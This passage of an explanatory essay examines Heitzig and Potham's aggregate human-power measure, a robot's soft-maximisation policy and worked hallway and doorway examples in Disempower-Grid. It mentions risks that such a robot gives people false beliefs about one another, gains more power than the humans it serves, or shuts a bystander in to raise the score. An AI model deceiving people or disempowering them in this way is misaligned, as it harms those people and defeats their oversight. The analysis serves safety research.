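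Because $L$ uses only the group's total at each moment, it doesn't depend on whether the same person always has less power. Suppose one person has 3 bits and another has 1 at every step. If they instead swapped positions at every step, neither $P$ nor $L$ would change. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham give an alternative that combines each person's power over their lifetime before combining across people. With $\xi$ and $\rho$ both at 1, it also scores the two arrangements equally, and taking turns scores higher only if $\xi$ is larger. They prefer the original order partly because it gives a measure of everyone's present power, which they want for comparing generations.

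The robot chooses actions with probabilities

$$\pi_r(a_r\mid s)\;\propto\;\left(\mathbb{E}\left[2^{-L(s')}\right]\right)^{-\beta_r}.$$

The robot is more likely to choose actions that lead to higher $L$, and a larger $\beta_r$ makes it more likely to choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They keep $\beta_r$ finite because the robot's model may be wrong and the measure probably misses some aspects of power, so fully maximising the measure could do harm.

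Softness also weakens the protection against unequal changes. In the example with 2 bits each, declining is better by only about 0.09 bits. If the robot can only accept or decline, and $\eta$ and $\rho$ are 1, it would decline about 58% of the time with $\beta_r = 5$, the value in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 training runs. To decline 95% of the time, it would need a $\beta_r$ of about 49. Making the change permanent wouldn't make the robot decline more often, because the difference in $L$ would stay the same.

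Heitzig and Potham identify another risk that arises only with several people. A robot might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would lead them to block each other's goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's own model predicts. Even with one person, the robot might gain more power than the person it helps, because $P$ counts only human power.

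### What the aggregate would do in the hallway

In Disempower-Grid, the bystander usually starts with more power than the user, which changes how an inequality-averse robot would behave. Suppose that in a hallway like the one described earlier, the user has 0 bits of human power while the assistant is in the way and the bystander has 3:

| Assistant's action | User (bits) | Bystander (bits) | Sum (bits) | $P$ at $\xi=1$ (bits) |
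|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the way | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.17 |
| Moves aside | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.42 |
| Pushes the box into the hallway | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.42 |

An assistant that counts only the user's power has no reason to prefer moving aside to pushing the box. An assistant that maximises either the sum or $P$ would move aside, because both are higher when the bystander keeps their power and the user loses nothing.

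If the assistant couldn't move aside, the sum would be 3 bits whether or not it pushed the box, but pushing the box would give a higher $P$. It would then favour shutting the bystander in, because the formula gives the most weight to the trapped user. This may be a fair exchange, but it is still disempowerment as Yang and colleagues define it.

Making people who start out equal unequal can also raise $P$. At the narrow doorway, suppose the only goals are the two sides of the door and each person has one attempt. When both are free, each person's power at the recommended $\zeta = 2$ is 0.322 bits, the same as their empowerment. Shutting one person in gives the other 1 bit and raises $P$ from −0.678 to −0.585. The robot would favour leaving both free only if $\xi$ were above about 2.25. Heitzig and Potham describe a similar exception for resources, which their robot normally divides equally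 but may give entirely to one person if an equal share is of little use to anyone.

They also suggest using the aggregate as a limit on an assistant that otherwise serves its user. In one version, the assistant may take an action only if the group's expected long-term power would be at least as high as if power stayed at its present level forever. This rule would stop an assistant from helping a powerful user at a weaker person's expense. It would still permit pushing the box in the hallway example if the resulting positions lasted, because $P$ would rise.

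Neither of Heitzig and Potham's papers tests these trade-offs in an environment like Disempower-Grid. The 2025 training runs had one robot and one person, and for one person $P$ is $\xi$ times their human power. The 2026 paper's four formal results about the robot's behaviour also involve only one person. Disempower-Grid would suit such a test because its later version has simulated people who plan a route to whatever goal they have, and calculating human power requires that kind of model. Comparing $P$ with the sum there could show whether $P$ protects bystanders better and how much worse off it leaves users.
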